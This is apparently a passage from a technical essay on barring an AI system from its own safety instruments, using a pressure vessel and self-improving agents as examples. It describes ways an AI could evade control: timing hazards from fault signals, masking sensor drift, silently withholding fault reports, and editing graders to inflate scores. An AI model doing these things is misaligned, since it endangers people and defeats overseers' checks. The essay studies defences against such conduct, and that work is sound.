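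The response to an alarm may still reveal a failure to the AI system, which can infer it from the heater's limit if that limit drops whenever a transmitter fails. Lowering the limit on random days as well is one remedy. On the illustrative figures, real faults would account for only 0.024 days of repair a year, so with 12 decoy days a year, a lowered limit would indicate a real fault about 0.2% of the time. False alarms also help hide real faults, which partly offsets their drawbacks. The hardware should enforce the lower limit so that the vessel is safe even if the AI system correctly guesses that a transmitter has failed.

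The monitor also makes the company less dependent on the AI system's fault reports, which can mislead or exhaust maintainers. The company can keep false reports from weakening the protection by controlling what they trigger automatically. In the three-transmitter vessel, a false report that leads to a bypass raises the chance of a missed shutdown about 170 times, from 0.005% to 0.8%. If the same report leads to a trip, the chance falls to 0.0016%. A report from the AI system should therefore be able to make the protection stricter but never looser. The system could still disrupt production by tripping transmitters until the vessel stopped, much as an attacker could force ConfGuard to refer nearly every case to a person, but the vessel would be in a safe state.

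The monitor's reliability would depend on what it has to check. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend highly assured "guards" of this kind for tasks that are hard to do but whose results are easy to check. Comparing two pressure readings fits that description well, but judging whether a camera image is genuine, or whether a test grader still measures good work, fits it badly. The National Academies note that a detector built from learned components will make errors too, and that engineers have to balance missed detections against false alarms. Measured error rates also predict performance only if the test cases resemble future failures, which nobody can confirm before the system is in use.

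A simple comparison of channels misses a frozen transmitter while the pressure is steady, so the monitor should also be able to require a pressure change at a random time or feed a test signal into the transmitter's electronics. The standard nuclear specifications include both a channel comparison every 12 hours and an operational test every 184 days, unless the plant has an approved programme that sets other intervals.

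The monitor is also a safety instrument, so the access ban has to cover it, and somebody has to maintain it. The monitor can send the relay a regular signal, with the timer starting whenever that signal stops. This is simpler than adding a second monitor, which would need monitoring too.

### Would an AI agent report the fault?

A company with a separate monitor would still want to know whether its AI system reports faults honestly. Recent experiments offer only indirect evidence. The models in the peer-preservation study were protecting another system, not dealing with a broken instrument that checks their own work. The breaches that Wang and colleagues found in self-improving agents often persisted, but that doesn't show that an agent noticed them and failed to report them.

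Researchers could test whether an agent reports faults by planting some in its log or grader during ordinary work and counting the reports. To distinguish deliberate silence from failure to notice, they could randomly assign trials to two conditions that differ only in whether a report lowers the agent's score. If the agent reported 95% of faults without the penalty and 85% with it, about 140 trials in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it reported all of 299 planted faults, researchers could say with 95% confidence that it reports at least 99% of them. The faults would also have to look natural, since an agent that recognised the test might report every fault.

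Even 299 reports out of 299 would apply only to the kinds of fault tested and to that version of the agent. A report from the AI system should start the timer at the vessel, as should the monitor's alarm or the contractor's findings. The absence of a report should never count as evidence that the transmitter works.

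## What the ban costs in capability and reliability

An AI system that can't touch its safety instruments can't maintain them, so the ban has drawbacks even when the system is honest. The system loses useful functions, work waits for a maintainer, faults go unnoticed between visits, and the company has to fund extra staff and equipment. These drawbacks can range from negligible to prohibitive, depending on the sensor.

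### Lost functions and waiting

With access to its safety instruments, an AI system could recalibrate a drifting sensor in minutes, turn a camera towards something it can't make out, or wipe a dirty lens. The National Academies suggest that a self-driving car could turn up its headlights to identify an object at night. A strict ban forbids this if the camera is a safety instrument and its lighting belongs to Θ. The National Academies also discuss learned components that keep adjusting their stated confidence as conditions change. Under a ban, a separate team would have to make those adjustments for any component that serves as a safety instrument. The barriers can also block harmless work. Jing's sandbox led to the refusal of 11.1% of ordinary tasks.

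A simple device can sometimes restore a function without giving the AI system access. For example, a timer can run a lens wiper every ten minutes. The wiper will often run when the lens is already clean, but the AI system can't use it to smear dirt across the lens.

Waiting matters more when the instrument needs attention more often. If mud covers a delivery robot's camera once a week and a cleaner takes four hours to arrive, the robot loses 2.4% of its working time. The pressure vessel's transmitter has a hidden failure about once a century, so even a week's wait for a repair causes little downtime on average.

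### Faults between visits

The calculation behind the vessel's 0.4% works for any test interval. If hidden failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour and a technician tests the transmitter every τ hours, the average probability that it has failed unnoticed is about

λτ/2.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses this approximation, which assumes quick repairs. With λ at 0.000001 per hour and a test every 8,760 hours, the result is about 0.0044, or roughly 0.4%.

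IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* by their average probability of failing when needed. Level 4 is the strictest. According to the instrument maker PR electronics, level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and level 1 from 0.01 up to 0.1.

| Time between tests | Average probability of a hidden failure | Level |
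|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | 2 |
| 3 years | 0.013 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.022 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.083 | 1 |

The last row uses the exact formula because λτ/2 slightly overstates the answer when λτ is large. The transmitter drops to level 1 once the interval exceeds about two years and three months.

The levels apply to the whole safety function, including the relay that cuts the heat. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs therefore advises that one module use no more than 10% of the range, or 0.001 for level 2. A single transmitter would need a test every 12 weeks to meet that limit, and a company that can't arrange visits that often would have to buy better or additional transmitters.

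HSE also limits the approximation to functions that the plant needs at most once a year and at most twice per test interval. With a test every three years, the approximation applies only if the pressure reaches the shutdown limit no more than twice between tests. An AI system that often runs the vessel close to its limit may break this condition, and the table would then be the wrong basis for a safety claim.

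Testing more often isn't always better, because technicians make mistakes. Suppose each visit has a probability e of leaving the transmitter disabled, and somebody notices after m hours. As long as m is shorter than the test interval, the transmitter is out of action for a fraction

λτ/2 + em/τ

of the time. The best interval is √(2em/λ). If one visit in 100 goes wrong and the mistake lasts two months, that is about seven months. Yearly tests would then leave the transmitter out of action 0.60% of the time, but tests every three months would raise this to 0.78%.

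### Calibrations that weren't needed

Nuclear plants have decades of records on how often technicians find a sensor that needs adjustment. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 5–10% of the sensors checked were outside their permitted error and needed adjustment. In an informal survey, one calibration cost $3,000 to $6,000, and a US plant's licence typically requires 50 to 150 calibrations in each round. On those figures, plants spent between $30,000 and $120,000 on calibrations for each sensor that needed adjustment.

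The visits also caused some errors. The US Electric Power Research Institute's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006) covers the Sizewell B reactor in England. Typically, less than about 5% of transmitters of the types used there drifted out of calibration in one fuel cycle of about 18 months. But staff errors during an outage left about 5% needing another calibration within a couple of months. Routine calibration may therefore have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

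At Sizewell, technicians needed about 25 days to calibrate all the transmitters inside the reactor's containment building, and adding technicians wouldn't have shortened this. The owner wanted to refuel in 20 days. EPRI estimated that avoiding the extra five days would save about $5 million per cycle, while skipping calibration of 50 transmitters would save only $150,000 in labour. Many US plants had less to gain because they already calibrated transmitters while the reactor was running.

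Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which sells a system for reducing these calibrations, wrote the Sizewell report, and its staff co-wrote the 2012 review, so there is reason for caution about the savings. The low drift rate is more credible because the plant's owner found the same in its own records, although the owner also stood to save money.

Instruments this stable lose little from a ban on self-calibration, because an AI system with access would rarely have anything to correct. Most of the expense comes from sending people to healthy transmitters on a fixed schedule. Coble and colleagues expect future reactors to run for four to six years between refuelling stops, compared with about 18 months when they were writing. If technicians could reach the instruments only during those stops, λτ/2 would roughly triple or quadruple.

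### Cheap sensors that drift

Air-quality networks have the opposite problem. Their sensors are cheap enough to install by the hundred but need frequent correction. *Agile Climate-Sensor Design and Calibration Algorithms Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier network whose data quickly deteriorated until most of it was unusable. Taking reference equipment to each sensor would have required a dedicated team. If 1,000 sensors each needed a one-hour visit every month, the visits would take 12,000 hours a year, or about seven full-time jobs.

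Copying one correction to every sensor doesn't solve this. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, placed pairs of cheap and more expensive sensors at five points in one university laboratory for six months. On average, the cheap thermometer on the east side of the room read 0.5°C above its partner, while the one in the centre read 2.3°C above. A correction that suited one would have left the other 1.8°C out. The reference sensors were just the more expensive models, so part of the difference may be their own error.

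A strict ban on a network like this would probably leave most sensors uncorrected most of the time. If a safety decision depends on these readings, the company may do better with a few stable instruments that a maintainer can visit.

### Where nobody can visit

Technicians don't visit a transmitter on the seabed, whether or not an AI system runs the equipment around it, and the ban also prevents the AI system from doing the technician's job. With no tests for 20 years, the transmitter would be unable to detect danger 8.3% of the time on average. Using three transmitters with two-out-of-three voting would reduce that to 2.5%, if they failed independently. Even with one transmitter, an automatic check that found 90% of failures within a day would reduce it to about 0.9%, provided that the equipment stopped whenever the check found a fault.

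If production continues until a ship arrives, the waiting time counts as well. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas that include the time to repair. With a six-month wait, the 0.9% becomes about 1.3%, roughly the same as with a full test every three years on land. Stopping production for those six months would be safe but expensive.

A maintainer can also work from a distance. Engineers on the ground routinely change the settings of spacecraft instruments by radio, and the ban allows this if the AI system on board can't issue the same commands. The instrument could accept only commands signed with the ground team's key. An AI system that controls the antenna could still delay or drop the commands, but not forge them. But the digital route to Θ stays open all the time, whereas a key switch at the vessel opens it for a few hours a year.

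A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. That is fast enough for recalibrating a camera but too slow for a landing, which is over in minutes. For such phases, designers have to rely on instruments that stay accurate without adjustment, or accept that the system on board will adjust its own instruments.

### Agents that improve their own tests

A software agent assigned to improve its own test software can't do so under a full ban, because that means changing Θ. Without the ban, though, it could easily cheat by making edits that inflate its score, as self-improving agents have done.

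The company can give such an agent two graders. The agent edits a working grader freely and uses it to choose between versions of its code. A separate team maintains a reference grader that the agent can't read or edit, and only the reference grader's result decides whether a new version goes into use. The agent keeps most of its speed, but the better tests it writes don't reach the reference grader until the team adopts them.

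Part of that adoption can be automatic. The team could keep 200 known wrong solutions and reject any proposed test that accepts one of them. A test that rejects all 200 probably accepts fewer than 1.5% of wrong solutions of the same kind (95% confidence). The agent must not see the 200, or it could write a test that catches them but misses other mistakes. The team also needs known correct solutions, since a test that rejects everything would reject all 200 wrong ones too. People would still have to review what remains, and reviewing 100 proposals a day at half an hour each would take 50 hours.

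The reference grader should report scores rarely, perhaps once a week. If the agent learned its score after every change, it could gradually find the grader's weaknesses even without access to the grader.

### What partial access gives back

Designers can separate the operating sensors from the safety sensors. The AI system may then calibrate, move and clean the sensors it uses for its work, but it has no access to the safety sensors. This restores almost all the functions lost to the ban but requires a second set of instruments. The Sizewell B nuclear plant has an independent backup protection system with its own sensors, which helps explain why it has about 2,500 transmitters, compared with about 800 at a typical plant of its type.

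The risk is that people may use the operating sensors to check the safety sensors. If the shutdown transmitter drifts 0.5 bar low, the AI system can lower its own transmitter's reading by 0.5 bar, and a monitor that compares the two will show no discrepancy. An honest AI system could do the same by mistake if it calibrated its transmitter against the shutdown transmitter. The monitor therefore needs a reading from at least one other sensor that the AI system can't calibrate.

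In read-only diagnosis, software compares the readings of several transmitters and selects the ones a technician should visit, but can't change the transmitters. Sizewell uses this method and also calibrates its four safety channels in rotation, one at each refuelling, so a technician visits every transmitter at least once every eight years. British regulators insisted that human analysts take part in the selection.

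*Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* considers a similar AMS method, which compares each transmitter with the average of its group. The method could identify 31 of 35 known transmitter failure modes. It also limits how long a group can go without at least one transmitter being calibrated, to guard against the whole group drifting together, which worried NRC staff. AMS reports approvals for six US reactor units and applications for 11 more.

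On the vessel's figures, if daily monitoring found 90% of failures and a test every eight years found the rest, the transmitter would have an undetected failure about 0.35% of the time, slightly less than with yearly tests and no monitoring. But a separate monitor should run the daily checks, because the acting AI system could use the results to time a hazard.

*Corrections to the AI system's own copy of the data.* Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, correct readings from dissolved-oxygen sensors without touching the sensors. A sensor's signal x depends on the oxygen level y through x = β₀ + β₁y, but the baseline β₀ and the sensitivity β₁ change as the sensor ages. Their method uses past calibrations to estimate the current value and uncertainty of each, then calculates y = (x − β₀)/β₁.

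The mean squared error fell by more than 20% on average and by up to 90%. The typical error, its square root, fell by about 11% on average and 68% at best. Visiting the most uncertain sensors more often, with the same number of calibrations, reduced the mean squared error across the network by another 11.4%. The method makes calibration visits more useful but doesn't replace them, because it still learns from them.

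The AI system can do all this to its own copy without breaking the ban. But the corrected copy may look better than the original, and people may start using it for safety decisions. If they do, the correction becomes part of Θ. Oceanographers handle a similar problem sensibly in Argo, a network of floats that they rarely recover. When a float's salinity sensor drifts, they publish adjusted values alongside the raw ones. At the vessel, the shutdown relay and the safety log should receive only the raw signal.

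The AI system can propose a change and leave a maintainer to decide whether to make it. This makes use of the AI system's knowledge of the plant, which helps most when a technician wouldn't know where to look, for example if a partly blocked pipe is slowing the transmitter's response. It helps little when a gauge would reveal the fault anyway. It also gives the AI system a way to influence its safety instruments through persuasion again, so the technician should measure first and read the proposal afterwards.

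### When the ban is worth its price

Under the ban, a maintainer has to recalibrate each instrument before its drift exceeds the allowed error, however the costs compare. A transmitter with an allowed error of 0.2 bar can go four years without adjustment if it drifts by 0.05 bar a year, but only four weeks if it drifts by 0.05 bar a week. If no maintainer can come that often, the company needs an instrument that drifts more slowly or a fixed automatic calibration, because the ban alone would leave it with unreliable readings.

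If the instrument passes that test, the company can compare the accidents the ban prevents with the accidents and expense it causes. Let

- p be the yearly probability of an accident through tampering that the ban would prevent,
- d be the number of times a year that the process would reach its limit for ordinary reasons,
- U₁ be the share of time that the instrument is blind under the ban, and U₀ the share if an honest AI system maintained it,
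- C be the yearly cost of the ban in staff, equipment and lost output,
- H be the cost of an accident.

The ban is worth its price when

p > d(U₁ − U₀) + C/H.

Suppose the vessel's pressure would reach the limit once in ten years, the ban costs $20,000 a year, and an explosion would cost $50 million. U₁ is 0.0044, and U₀ is close to zero if the AI system would otherwise test the transmitter every day. The right-hand side is then about 0.0008, so the ban pays if it prevents more than one accident in about 1,200 years of operation. Nobody knows p for a real AI system. To show with 95% confidence that p was too low for the ban to pay, the company would need about 3,600 vessel-years without such an accident, all with the same AI system having access to the transmitter. For a vessel like this, the ban seems clearly worth having.

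Spending $5,000 a year on a ban to protect a $2,000 crop from a greenhouse robot can't pay off, because C/H is already more than 1. For the unvisited seabed transmitter, blindness is a bigger problem than cost. At the same rate of one demand in ten years, the first term alone is 0.0083, ten times the vessel's whole threshold. Adding the automatic check and stopping production when it finds a fault reduces that term to about 0.0009, but each stop adds to C.

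When an accident would be catastrophic, C/H is close to zero and the comparison is between accidents from ordinary failures and accidents from tampering. A ban could still be a mistake if it left an instrument unable to detect danger so often that ordinary failures caused more harm than tampering would have. The remedy is usually better monitoring or easier access for the maintainer, since both reduce U₁ without giving the AI system a route to Θ.
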